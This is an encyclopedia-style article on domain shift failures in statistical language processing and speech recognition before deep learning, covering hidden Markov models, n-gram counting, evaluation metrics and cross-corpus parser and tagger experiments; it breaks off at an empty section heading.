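# Domain shift failures in statistical language processing and speech recognition before deep learning

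## How speech and language systems learned from data before deep learning

Statistical language processing uses probabilities estimated from a corpus, a large collection of text or recorded speech, to label, analyse, transcribe or translate language. From the late 1980s to the early 2010s, before deep neural networks took over, this was the usual way to build speech recognizers, translation systems, part-of-speech taggers (which label each word as a noun, verb and so on) and parsers (which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence). These systems did well on material like their training corpus and often much worse on anything else. Researchers call the cause domain shift, which is a difference between the material a system was trained on and the material people use it on. A domain is a body of text or speech treated as a single kind, by topic, genre, style, speakers or recording conditions,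 though researchers have not agreed on an exact definition.

The people who brought in statistical methods had offered them as a cure for a similar weakness in the systems that came before.

### The complaint against hand-written rules

Until the late 1980s, nearly every system for analysing text used rules that linguists or programmers wrote by hand. Marcus (1994), in *New Trends in Natural Language Processing*, recalls that developers often built a grammar around a small set of example sentences, in many cases fewer than several hundred. These systems worked tolerably when people typed questions into them, mostly because users soon learned which phrasings to avoid. Marcus also reports an informal 1990 study that tested a range of the best parsers in the United States on Associated Press newswire sentences of thirteen words or fewer, which had not been written to suit a parser. Most of the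 parsers missed the one correct analysis for more than 60 percent of the sentences.

That figure combines two faults. Large grammars allowed enormous numbers of analyses per sentence and had no good way to rank them, and quite often the correct analysis was not among them. In *XTAG System*, Doran, Egedi and colleagues come closer to isolating the second fault by counting how often a large hand-written English grammar produced any analysis. It did so for 75 percent of 1,611 sentences from IBM computer manuals but only 39 percent of 6,364 Wall Street Journal sentences, even though they used only Journal sentences of fifteen words or fewer.

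Magerman (1994), in *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, saw no reason to think that the obvious remedy, adding more rules, would ever converge, because a change that accounts for a new sentence may undo the fix for an old one. Marcus suspected that large grammars, like very large software projects, run into a barrier because their parts interact so much that a team cannot divide the work. Almost all the large grammars then in existence had each been written by one person working alone.

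Speech recognition had run into the limits of hand-written rules earlier. In 1971 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department asked five groups to build systems that would recognize a 1,000-word vocabulary in a narrow domain with under 10 percent error. HARPY, from Carnegie Mellon University, technically met these terms by using a network, compiled in advance, of every sentence it might have to recognize. Magerman attributes "brittleness" to the hand-written sound and language rules of that generation. Rule brittleness here means that a hand-written system fails on input its designers did not foresee. The rules might handle one speaker and a small vocabulary, but they never scaled up. Magerman sees no theoretical reason why a rule-based recognizer could not have wide coverage, but says nobody had come close to building one.

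### The statistical turn

Church and Mercer (1993), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*, trace the change to learning from data back to a speech group at IBM in the 1970s. The group inherited a recognizer with hand-tuned penalties and bonuses that got 35 percent of its test sentences right. They replaced these with probabilities estimated from recordings, and the figure rose to 82 or 83 percent. Then they began removing expert knowledge from the system. With only one pronunciation for each word, it still got 75 percent. With no pronunciations, so that the program treated "through" as if the speaker sounded every letter, it got 43 percent after training, which was better than the hand-tuned original.

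The experiment's conditions were easy. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009), who led the group, recalls that its first sentences came from a small artificial grammar and that native speakers read them aloud in a soundproof room. Because the training and test sentences were of the same kind, the experiment showed that estimating from data beats guessing on familiar material, but it did not test unfamiliar material.

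Work on text turned to learning from data about a decade after speech recognition did. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, cites an analysis of some 16,500 papers that puts the start of the shift in 1988, and he describes the motives as practical. In his account, researchers had been stuck on problems that seemed to need full human understanding, and funding had become scarce in the "AI winter" of 1987 to 1993. More text was becoming available than ever before, and simple tasks such as tagging promised steady results, so working on them was better than doing nothing.

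Church and Mercer offered broad, possibly superficial coverage of unrestricted text instead of deep analysis of restricted domains. They reported that most taggers got at least 95 percent of words right "with practically no restrictions on the input text". Magerman promised that a speech recognizer could be moved to a new domain or speaker just by retraining it. These claims conflict, because a system that really works on any input needs no retraining. If a system does need retraining for each new domain, somebody has to collect the data each time.

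John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, complained in 1969 that success rates in speech recognition were hard to interpret, because a figure such as 95 percent correct applied only under certain conditions and performance fell drastically when they changed. Church points out that a 1993 reply, which set out to show the field's progress, conceded that error rates in "real-world" conditions were still much higher than in the laboratory.

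### Inside a speech recognizer

A speech recognizer first measures the spectrum of the signal (its mix of frequencies) over a window of about 20 milliseconds. It does this every 10 milliseconds, which gives 100 measurements, called frames, per second. In the simple design that *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* describes, the program then replaces each spectrum with the nearest of 256 stored templates, so one second of speech becomes a string of 100 symbols.

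The acoustic model scores how well such a string fits a sequence of speech sounds. It consists of hidden Markov models (HMMs), usually one for each sound in each context of neighbouring sounds. An HMM is a set of states with two tables of probabilities, one for moving from state to state and one for emitting each of the 256 symbols while in a given state. Three states are enough for a speech sound, roughly one each for its beginning, middle and end. Each state can loop back to itself, so the model fits both slow and fast speech. To score a stretch of sound, the program multiplies the probabilities along a path through the states. The path is "hidden" because many paths could have produced the same symbols. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable one without trying them all. Training estimates the probabilities in both tables automatically from recorded speech.

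A pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds that make up each word. In Jelinek's example, "table" becomes T EI B L, and the program joins the HMMs for those four sounds. The last component, the language model, gives the probability of a sequence of words before the program considers the audio.

One rule combines the parts. Write A for the observed sound and W for a candidate sequence of words. The recognizer should pick the W that is most probable given A. By Bayes' theorem that probability equals P(A given W) times P(W), divided by P(A), and since P(A) is the same for every candidate it drops out:

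Ŵ = the W that maximizes P(A | W) × P(W)

Church and Mercer note that "writer" and "rider" sound nearly identical in many American dialects. Suppose the sound fits "Joe is a rider of novels" twice as well as "Joe is a writer of novels", but the language model considers the "writer" sentence fifty times as probable. Multiplying the acoustic and language model scores favours "writer" by 25 to 1. Domain shift can make either score unreliable without affecting the other. A new accent or microphone changes how the same words sound, while a new topic or style changes which words people are likely to say.

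### Learning by counting

When Jelinek's group needed a language model for real English, a linguist colleague offered to "just make a little grammar", and never did. They counted words instead. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n minus 1 words before it. With n equal to 3, a trigram model, the estimate is a ratio of two counts:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = Count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / Count(w₁ w₂)

If "the stock" occurs 100 times in the training text and "the stock market" 40 times, "market" gets a probability of 0.4 after "the stock". A trigram, or three-word sequence, that never occurred would get a probability of zero, and the recognizer could never output it, so developers smooth the estimates, for instance by mixing in the ratios for word pairs and single words. Rosenfeld's *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* reports that even after 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the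 trigrams in new articles from the same source had not appeared in the training text.

A tagger learns in much the same way from text that people have labelled by hand. It needs one table for how often each word occurs with each tag, P(word | tag), and another for how often each tag follows the one or two tags before it. It then gives a sentence the sequence of tags with the highest product of these probabilities. Church and Mercer estimate that the word table alone is enough to settle 90 percent of tags. In the Brown Corpus, a million-word sample of American English, for example, "see" is a verb 771 times out of 772. But a word that never occurred in training has no entry in the table, and Marcus warns that a tagger with no provision for such words might get only 70 or 80 percent of new text right. Taggers usually guessed the tag of an unknown word from its capital letters and last three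 letters.

A statistical parser learns from a treebank, a collection of sentences that annotators have marked with their grammatical structure. Magerman gives two commands as an example. In "Print the file on the printer", the last phrase goes with the verb, while in "Print the file in the buffer", it goes with "file". A grammarian would try to write a rule to distinguish them. In *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing*, Magerman instead broke each tree in a treebank into a series of small decisions and had a program estimate the probability of each choice from the surrounding words and structure. The parser then analyzed a new sentence by finding the series of decisions whose probabilities had the highest product. The standard treebank for English was the Wall Street Journal (WSJ) part of the Penn Treebank. On WSJ sentences of up to 40 words, Magerman's parser reached 86 percent precision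 and recall.

### The scores

Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If a parser proposes 10 phrases, 8 of them correct, and the treebank has 16, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. Researchers also use F1 to evaluate name recognizers, programs that find the names of people, places and organizations in text.

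Some parsers link each word to another word, its head, instead of building phrases. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share of words with both the right head and the right relation to it. If a parser finds the right head for 18 of the 20 words in a sentence but labels one of those links "object" instead of "subject", the LAS is 17 out of 20, or 85 percent.

Taggers are scored by the percentage of words they tag correctly, which can be misleading. If errors are independent, a tagger with 97 percent accuracy gets every word right in about 54 percent of 20-word sentences, and one with 90 percent accuracy does so in about 12 percent.

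Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "send the report to the London office today" and the recognizer prints "send a report to London office to day", it has substituted "a" for the first "the", deleted the second, and turned "today" into "to day", which counts as one substitution and one insertion. Four errors over eight spoken words give a WER of 50 percent. WER can exceed 100 percent because insertions count as errors.

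Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is two to the power of the average number of bits needed to encode each word using the model. At 6 bits per word, the perplexity is 64, which is equivalent to choosing among 64 equally likely words at each step. Each additional bit per word doubles the perplexity. Perplexity is only loosely related to recognition errors. Rosenfeld considers a 5 percent reduction in perplexity usually negligible in practice, and a 10 to 20 percent reduction noteworthy but no guarantee of fewer errors.

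BLEU scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. If the reference is "the committee approved the budget on Monday" and the output is "the committee approved the plan on Monday", the output shares 6 of its 7 single words with the reference, 4 of its 6 pairs, 2 of its 5 triples and 1 of its 4 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of those four fractions is 0.49, so BLEU is 49 on the usual scale of 100. BLEU also penalizes output that is shorter than the reference, but here the lengths match. One wrong word in seven cuts the score by about half, which is why researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set.

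### The assumption underneath

Church and Mercer explain that one tests a language model by collecting two independent samples from the same source, fitting the model to the first and measuring its performance on the second. Testing on the training text would make the model look better than it is. This procedure detects a model that has merely memorized its training text, but not one that depends on the source, because both samples come from that source.

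All the learned systems above rely on the assumption that training and test examples are drawn from the same probability distribution. As the corpus grows, probabilities estimated from counts approach the correct values if this assumption holds, but otherwise they approach the wrong ones, and more text of the same kind does not help. The assumption may not hold well even within a single corpus. When Church and Mercer divided the Brown Corpus into ten equal segments, they found 58 and 57 occurrences of the word "Kennedy" in the first two segments and none in the last three.

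A WSJ-trained tagger could mistake the verb "stock" for a noun in this invented sentence from a handbook for anglers: "Stock the pond and net the trout." In financial news, "stock" is nearly always a noun, and sentences seldom open with a command. For each tag, the tagger multiplies three probabilities. With made-up but plausible figures for the noun, these are the chance that a sentence opens with a noun (0.1), that a noun is "stock" (0.008) and that an article follows a noun (0.01), which gives 8 in a million. The corresponding figures for the verb might be 0.002, 0.0004 and 0.3, which gives 0.24 in a million. The noun's score is more than thirty times higher, although the article after "stock" is strong evidence for a verb. The tagger may well get "net" wrong too, since the word is familiar from "net income". Counts from the handbook itself would reverse the result. This is a silent error,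 meaning a wrong output with no sign that it may be wrong.

Doran and colleagues came across a real case of domain shift by accident. Their hand-written grammar used a tagger trained on Wall Street Journal text to narrow down each word's possible tags. The system succeeded on 87 percent of 143 short noun phrases with the tagger off, but on only 65 percent with it on. They attributed the drop to the phrases being shorter than the sentences in the tagger's training text.

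Dataset brittleness is the failure of a learned system on input unlike its training data. The term fairly echoes the older complaint that hand-written systems were brittle, and Rosenfeld lists "brittleness across domains" first among the known weaknesses of statistical language models. It is less clear whether one kind of brittleness replaced the other. Learned systems may have lost about as much accuracy on sentences their training corpus lacked as rule-based systems lost on sentences the rule-writer didn't foresee. The problem may instead have shrunk, if learned systems lose accuracy on unfamiliar text but still outperform hand-written ones there. Or failures may have become harder to notice. The XTAG grammar returned no analysis for most of its Wall Street Journal sentences, which a user can see, whereas Magerman's parser constructs a complete analysis for every sentence, right or wrong.

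## Corpus studies of what counts as a domain

Measuring domain shift requires deciding where one domain ends and the next begins. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) gives a formal definition from machine learning, in which a domain is a feature space (for example, all the ways to describe a text by its words) together with a probability distribution over that space. Taken literally, this makes the March and April issues of one newspaper two domains, since their word frequencies will differ slightly. Ramponi and Plank observe that in practice researchers usually treat whatever coherent corpus they have as a domain. Its texts may share a topic, genre, style, medium, source, period or several of these.

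The WSJ treebank, the standard example of a domain, contains reviews and other genres as well as news, though nearly everyone treats it as news. A parser's score on "in-domain" WSJ text is therefore an average over several kinds of writing.

### Genre, register and style

Linguists had more words for these differences, though they did not agree on how to use them either. In *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, Lee (2001) found that one scholar listed recipes as an example of both a genre and a register. The linguist J. R. Martin placed genre above register, while Gunther Kress treated genre as one component of register.

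Lee proposed that genre and register are two ways of looking at the same text. Genre is the culturally recognized category a text belongs to, such as a will or an affidavit. Register is the kind of language that goes with a situation, such as the legal English of both. Style is how a particular writer or speaker uses language. Domain is only the subject field, a much narrower meaning than parsing researchers give the word.

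Lee needed these distinctions to label the 4,124 texts of the British National Corpus (BNC), a large collection of British writing and speech. Its compilers had sorted the written texts by subject field, but put novels, poems and plays together as "imaginative". The documentation didn't show that a file called "The kiosk on the brink" was a collection of poems, and some files with "lecture" in the title were classroom discussions. The categories of the LOB corpus, a British counterpart of the Brown Corpus, mixed types of story, such as "Science fiction", with subjects, such as "Religion". Satoshi Sekine used Brown categories of the same sort to test a parser across genres.

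Lee, working alone, assigned every BNC text to one of 70 genres and conceded that some of the decisions were debatable. A reply, *Text Categories and Corpus Users*, defended the original categories, arguing that each contained enough varied texts to support generalizations about it. That is a fair defence of using the categories to study averages, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a tagger fails on poems.

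### Biber's dimensions

In *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), Douglas Biber started from the language of the texts rather than their labels. He counted 67 features, including past-tense verbs, pronouns, contractions and prepositions, in 481 spoken and written English texts. He then used factor analysis to find groups of features whose frequencies rise and fall together, and each group defined a dimension. The most important dimension runs from "involved" texts such as conversations, with many contractions, uses of "you" and verbs like "think", to "informational" texts such as official documents, with many nouns, prepositions and long words. A text's score on this dimension is the sum of its standardized counts for the involved features minus the sum for the informational features.

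Biber later used the dimensions to sort individual texts into eight types that cut across genres. A biography and a novel can belong to the same type, because both tell a story in the past tense and the third person. Lee questioned whether the dimensions were statistically stable and whether it was useful to know that 29 percent of official documents were "scientific exposition".

For parsing, that result may be more useful than Lee allows. A parser uses words and constructions, not genre labels, so it may well make the same errors on an official document written like a scientific paper as on an actual scientific paper. But Biber chose the features to describe English, and their frequencies alone do not show which of them affect a parser.

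### Topic against genre

Most pairs of corpora differ in both topic and genre. Van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a Domain?*, separated the two by collecting Arabic news articles and the readers' comments beneath them, so that both genres covered the same topics in similar amounts. They trained a translation system on equal amounts of each genre, about 6 million Arabic words each, and scored its English output with BLEU.

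| Topic | News articles | Comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 19.2 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Economy | 19.9 | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| Health | 19.3 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Politics | 21.3 | 13.6 | 7.7 |
| Security | 19.3 | 16.2 | 3.1 |
| All | 19.9 | 16.0 | 3.9 |

With articles and comments pooled, the topics differed from each other by only 0.6 points on average, so van der Wees and colleagues concluded that genre matters far more than topic. But politics had the highest score of any topic among the articles and the lowest among the comments, and pooling makes the two nearly cancel out. How much scores fell from articles to comments therefore depended heavily on the topic. About a quarter of the unknown words in the political texts were dialect forms, often an Egyptian future tense, which van der Wees and colleagues link to articles about elections in Egypt.

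The system also failed for different reasons in the two genres. It translated by joining stored pairs of Arabic and English phrases. It had seen almost every Arabic word in both genres, but it had stored the right translation for 74 percent of single-word phrases in the articles and only 56 percent in the comments. A bilingual speaker classified the words it had never seen. In the articles, 78 percent of these were rare but correct, such as names and technical terms. In the comments, only 10 percent were, and 43 percent were spelling errors. A longer list of names would therefore help with the articles but do little for the comments.

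"Genre" in this study still covers spelling, dialect, formality and who is writing. In *Data point selection for genre-aware parsing*, Rehbein and Bildhauer considered it far from clear how much subject and genre each affect parsing.

### The variety space

Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, argued for giving up sharp categories. In Plank's view, newswire became the standard largely because it was available, and a field that started today might treat social media as normal and newspaper headlines as the odd dialect. Plank described language as a "variety space" whose many dimensions include dialect, topic, genre and the writer's age. A dataset is a sample of texts X and labels Y from the distribution P(X, Y | V), where V stands for the values of these hidden factors. A domain is a region of the space, and some texts are more typical of it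 than others.

Plank ran an HMM tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal on two samples of Twitter posts. It tagged 90 percent of words correctly in one sample and 66 percent in the other, so Twitter is hardly a single domain. Foster (2012), in *Parsing the Language of Web 2.0*, had already objected to treating user-written web text in general as one domain, and the organizers of a 2012 shared task remarked that web domains are hard even to list.

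Nobody can locate a text in the variety space. Plank admits that researchers know neither how many hidden factors there are nor what they are. The idea explains why two samples with the same label may behave differently, but it can't predict which will be harder to tag. Plank (2026) still uses it in *Beyond the Standard*.

### Measuring the distance between texts

Engineers mostly avoided defining a domain and instead measured how far a new text lies from the training text. The simplest measure is the out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rate, the share of words in the new text that never occur in the training text. For a WSJ-trained system, Foster reports OOV rates of 2.8 percent on other WSJ text, 6.8 percent on a football forum and 16.6 percent on Twitter. Tagging accuracy fell in the same order, from about 96 percent to 93 to 85. OOV rates are hard to compare between studies. Plank, for example, reports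 20 percent for WSJ test text.

Perplexity also depends on word order. A researcher trains an n-gram model on the source text and computes its perplexity on the target text. Familiar words in unfamiliar sequences raise the perplexity but leave the OOV rate unchanged.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two probability distributions, usually of words. Suppose that a scrap of financial news and a scrap of the anglers' handbook contain only three different words between them:

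| Word | News (P) | Handbook (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| market | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| trout | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The calculation starts with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of each text from the average, which is a sum over all words w:

KL(P, M) = Σ P(w) × log₂(P(w) / M(w))

For the news, "stock" contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0, "market" contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5, and "trout" contributes nothing because its probability is zero. The total is 0.5. The handbook's total is also 0.5, all of it from "trout". The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the two totals, 0.5 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for texts with no words in common. Comparing P directly with Q would require dividing by zero, because "market" has probability zero in the handbook.

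In this example, "stock" adds nothing to the distance because it is equally frequent in both texts, but its switch from noun to verb causes errors in a WSJ-trained tagger. Adding grammatical features to the comparison can help. Plank cites a finding that commands, like the one in the handbook, are about a hundred times as frequent in a treebank of web text as in newswire. Theorists later proposed a distance based on how well a classifier can distinguish the two domains.

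### Whether distance predicts errors

If measures of corpus similarity predicted accuracy, a user could estimate how much accuracy a system would lose on new text without paying anyone to annotate it. In *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation*, Van Asch and Daelemans (2010) reported a linear relation between the similarity of two corpora and the accuracy of a tagger trained on one and tested on the other.

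Parsers are less consistent. In *Correlating Natural Language Parser Performance with Statistical Measures of the Text*, Zhang and Wang divided the Brown part of the Penn Treebank into 97 pieces of about 250 sentences and ran five parsers on each. Four were trained on the WSJ. The fifth, ERG, used a large hand-written grammar and learned from WSJ data only how to choose among the analyses that the grammar allows. Zhang and Wang correlated each parser's scores with the average sentence length and with the shares of words and three-tag sequences that were absent from the WSJ training text. A correlation of -1 means that scores fall in a straight line as the measure rises, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

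| Parser | Sentence length | Unknown words | Unknown tag sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikel | -0.52 | -0.22 | -0.03 |
| Stanford | -0.15 | -0.26 | -0.41 |
| MST | -0.05 | -0.26 | -0.46 |
| Malt | -0.04 | -0.31 | -0.53 |
| ERG | -0.61 | -0.31 | -0.08 |

Unfamiliar tag sequences were associated with lower scores for three of the learned parsers but had little association with the scores of ERG, whose constructions did not come from the WSJ. ERG instead scored lower on long sentences, because it more often found no analysis for them. So no single measure of distance from the WSJ is equally relevant to every parser. Longer sentences also tend to be harder to parse within the WSJ, so sentence length is not really a measure of domain shift.

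Zhang and Wang called performance "largely predictable" from the three measures together, with combined correlations of 0.60 to 0.81. The measures therefore account for between 36 and 66 percent of the variation (the square of the correlation), which is useful for choosing a parser but leaves a lot unexplained.

Plank's *Improved statistical measures to assess natural language parser performance across domains* (2010) repeated the exercise in Dutch and added perplexity as a measure. The training material was newspaper text and the test material was 95 Wikipedia articles. Perplexity correlated best with accuracy, at -0.68 for the MST parser, -0.57 for Malt and -0.33 for Alpino, a parser with a hand-written grammar. Unknown tag sequences, which had been very informative in English, showed no relation to accuracy for any of the three parsers, perhaps because the tags were different and Dutch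 word order is freer.

These correlations depend on leaving out three articles about cycling races, which consist mostly of lists of winners. When the articles are included, the correlations for Malt and Alpino are close to zero. The lists are full of unknown names and have very high perplexity. MST had its worst scores on them, while Malt and Alpino did well. Plank had a reason to treat them as outliers, but users would most want a warning about this kind of input.

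The OOV rate has a similar problem. Across ten test sets in the 2016 study, Plank found a correlation of -0.70 between OOV rate and tagging accuracy. Three of the ten were in Danish, Portuguese and Swedish, which an English tagger would not be expected to handle. Without those and the harder Twitter sample, the correlation was 0.23, which is not statistically significant and is positive where a negative correlation would be expected. Two sets of reviews had about as few unknown words as the WSJ test text, yet the HMM tagger scored about ten points lower on them.

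Similarity measures can be less precise when they are used to choose training data, because they only have to rank the candidates. Plank and van Noord (2011) tested ways of finding the articles most similar to a given test text and training a parser on those. One method used a topic model, which learns from unlabelled text to describe each article as a mixture of topics, each with its own word probabilities. This method produced better training sets than random selection in English and Dutch. In English it also did better than selection by hand-assigned labels, which suggests that human categories are not the best way to choose training data for a parser.

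None of these studies can establish which difference causes an error, since unknown words, unusual constructions and informal spelling tend to occur together. Zhang and Wang also point to earlier work that traced many apparent parsing errors to differences in annotation conventions between corpora. Finding a cause requires changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. Foster did this on a small scale by correcting the spelling and word divisions in football forum posts by hand before parsing them. The parser's F1 was still only 78, against 89 on WSJ text, so spelling cannot be the whole explanation. For example, the parser analysed "Doesn't change the result!" as a question because the writer had left out the subject. All the words in that sentence are common, so the OOV rate would not have predicted this error.

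## Parsers and part-of-speech taggers tested across corpora

Researchers usually measure the effect of a domain shift by training a parser or tagger on one corpus, then testing it on held-out text from that corpus and on text from another. People quote the drop between the two scores, but it is ambiguous because the second corpus may be harder for any parser. Careful studies therefore also report the score of a system trained and tested on the second corpus. If that system does much better there than the one trained elsewhere, the loss comes from the training text, but if it does just as badly, the second corpus is probably hard.

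The third score requires a treebank of the target domain, and treebanks are expensive. In *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*, McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) thought it unlikely that many large treebanks would ever exist for new genres. Most of the early evidence comes from the Brown Corpus, because the Penn Treebank included parts of it as well as the WSJ.

### Grammars for fiction and for news

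In *The Domain Dependence of Parsing*, Sekine (1997) began by counting grammatical rules in the 15 genres of the Brown Corpus. The most frequent rule in press reports, which builds a prepositional phrase from a preposition and a noun phrase, made up 8.4 percent of the rules used. The most frequent rule in romance stories, which makes a noun phrase from a single pronoun, made up 9.5 percent. Each genre also had many constructions that were at least five times as frequent there as in the corpus as a whole.

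Sekine then trained a parser on about 48,000 words at a time. The training text came from the same genre as the test text, from a mixture of eight genres, or from only the four non-fiction or the four fiction genres among them. A general dictionary supplemented the words in the training text, so unknown words should have played little part in the results. These F1 scores, for four of the eight genres, follow from Sekine's figures for precision and recall:

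| Test text | Trained on same genre | All eight genres | Non-fiction | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports | 65.4 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 60.7 |
| General fiction | 69.7 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 70.3 |
| Adventure | 72.2 | 71.6 | 69.2 | 73.3 |
| Romance | 66.0 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 64.6 |

Training on fiction and testing on non-fiction, or the reverse, lowered scores by one to five points compared with training on the same genre. Vocabulary differences were largely controlled for, so most of that loss must come from differences in sentence structure. The broad mixture was not the best training material for any of the eight genres. The parser did slightly better on general fiction and adventure when trained on mixed fiction than when trained on the same genre alone. Sekine attributed this to the small samples, since 48,000 words of one genre leave gaps that similar genres can fill.

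Text from other domains was a poor substitute for text from the target domain, even in larger amounts. Sekine needed three or four times as much mixed text to match a grammar learned from 48,000 words of press reports, and less than twice as much fiction to match one learned from romance. Sekine concluded that developers should prepare a separate grammar for each domain, a position McClosky and colleagues called coherent but "far from the majority view".

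Sekine's parser was weak, though. Its scores were some 20 points below what Magerman had reported on the WSJ, and they stopped improving after 20,000 to 60,000 words of training text. In some tests they fell, because the larger grammars exhausted the computer's memory on long sentences. A parser that could learn more from a large corpus might have gained more from mixed text.

### From the Wall Street Journal to the Brown Corpus

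The best-known measurement is by Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, who used a stronger parser and much more training text. Michiel Bacchiani and others later ran the same comparison with another parser. McClosky and colleagues set the F1 scores side by side:

| Parser | Trained and tested on WSJ | Trained on WSJ, tested on Brown | Trained and tested on Brown | Trained on both, tested on Brown |
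|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gildea's | 86.4 | 80.6 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| Bacchiani's | 87.0 | 81.1 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Gildea's WSJ-trained parser scored 5.8 points lower on the Brown Corpus than on WSJ text. Training on Brown text recovered 3.4 of those points, the part of the loss due to domain shift. The other 2.4 may reflect harder text or a smaller training set. Versley (2005) points out in *Parser evaluation across Text Types* that Gildea's Brown training set had only half as many sentences as the WSJ one.

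An earlier experiment by Adwait Ratnaparkhi, which Versley describes, kept the amount of training text equal. A WSJ-trained parser lost 5 to 7 percent on three sections of the Brown Corpus, two of them fiction. Parsers trained and tested on the same corpus scored within 1 percent of each other, whichever corpus it was. So the Brown text was barely harder to parse, and nearly all of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test text. Gildea's figure of 3.4 points is therefore probably an underestimate of that effect.

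The results in the last column of the table agree with Sekine's. Adding the whole WSJ training set to the Brown training set roughly tripled the amount of text and raised Gildea's score by 0.3. Bacchiani achieved a gain of 0.9 by giving the Brown sentences more weight.

Versley cites a result by Brian Roark and Bacchiani, whose parser trained on the Brown Corpus did 10 percent worse on WSJ text than a parser trained on a similar amount of WSJ text. This goes against what one might expect, that the Brown Corpus, with its many genres, would prepare a parser for unfamiliar text better than a single newspaper would.

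Parsers improved quickly in these years, mostly by using more features of the WSJ treebank, and McClosky and colleagues examined the concern that they had become too finely tuned to it. Eugene Charniak's widely used parser scored 89.7 on the WSJ and 82.9 on Brown. Its 6.8-point drop was slightly larger than that of Gildea's parser, but it scored higher on both corpora, which suggests that progress on the WSJ had not come at the expense of other text. On transcripts of telephone conversations, which are much further from newspaper prose, Charniak's parser scored 74.0.

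### What word pairs contributed

Gildea also tested how much the parser relied on statistics about pairs of words. Like most strong parsers of the time, it estimated how likely a word is to depend on another particular word, for instance how likely "shares" is as the object of "sell". Removing all of these statistics lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percent, even though they seem more closely tied to financial news than anything else the parser learned.

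The accepted explanation was that most word pairs are too rare for the parser to have seen them in training. Bikel (2004), in *A Distributional Analysis of a Lexicalized Statistical Parsing Model*, at first found support for it. Bikel's parser had a usable count for only 1.49 percent of the word-pair probabilities it looked up, but that figure included analyses that the parser considered and then dropped. When Bikel restricted the search to the analyses that the parser finally chose, the share rose to 28.8 percent. So the parser did use the pairs, but they made almost no difference because the probabilities were nearly the same with or without the second word.

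Word pairs added only half a point to the parser's score on text from its training domain, so it could not lose much more than that when they stopped being useful, unless they caused new errors. Most of the six points lost on the Brown Corpus must therefore have come from something more general than memorized phrases from business news.

### Web text

*Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web* (Petrov and McDonald, 2012) reports the largest comparison of the period, in which eleven research groups submitted 20 systems. The groups could train on 30,060 annotated WSJ sentences and on unannotated web text (between 27,000 and 2 million sentences of each kind), but not on annotated web text. The official test sets were 1,744 sentences from the question site Yahoo! Answers, 1,195 from newsgroups and 1,906 from reviews of local businesses. Petrov and McDonald also tested every system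 on the WSJ and added a baseline parser trained only on the WSJ.

| Test text | OOV rate (%) | Baseline F1 | Best system's F1 | Baseline tagging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 11.5 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 97.1 |
| Newsgroups | 23.1 | 78.1 | 84.3 | 91.2 |
| Reviews | 29.5 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| Answers | 27.7 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 90.2 |

The baseline lost about 11 points on average. The best system, which combined several parsers and used the unannotated text, lost 7. It also beat the baseline by more than two points on the WSJ, so some of its advantage was general. Petrov and McDonald could not tell whether combined systems resist domain shift or are just better parsers.

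Parsers' scores on the three kinds of web text rose and fell together, but correlated much more weakly with their scores on the Wall Street Journal (WSJ). The dependency parser that did best on the web text came seventh on the WSJ. Two constituency parsers had almost the same WSJ scores, 88.2 and 88.4, but scored 77.1 and 81.6 on the web text.

The blog post *Graphs for SANCL-2012 web parsing results* (2012) plotted the scores and found that parsers with higher WSJ accuracy still tended to have higher web accuracy. The published figures for the nine phrase-building systems, including the baseline, give a correlation of about 0.85. WSJ scores were therefore a fair way to tell good parsers from bad ones, but not to choose between two good ones for use on the web.

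A commenter on the post raised a better objection, that the correlation holds between different research groups' systems but need not hold when one group adjusts its own. The commenter cited a parser from the Harbin Institute of Technology that its developers had adapted to the web. Its WSJ score fell by less than 0.1 points, and its web score rose by about the same amount. The argument is sound, but such small changes hardly support it.

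### Tweets

The largest drop in a treebank test of English came on text from Twitter. In *#hardtoparse* (2011), Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues annotated 519 sentences from tweets and ran a WSJ-trained tagger and the Malt dependency parser on about half of them. Tagging accuracy fell from 96.3 percent on WSJ text to 84.1 percent on the tweets, and the parser's labeled attachment score fell from 88.0 to 67.3.

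Malt takes its tags from the tagger, so a wrong tag can lead to a wrong analysis. In a baseball fan's tweet, "i heart beltran", the tagger labelled "i" a foreign word and "heart" a noun. The parser then made "beltran" the head of the sentence, with the other two words as its modifiers. To measure the effect of such errors, Foster and colleagues gave the parser the correct tags. The LAS rose to 78.3 on tweets and to 90.0 on the WSJ. This narrowed the gap between them from 20.7 points to 11.6, so tagging errors accounted for nearly half of the loss.

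### Causes of the errors

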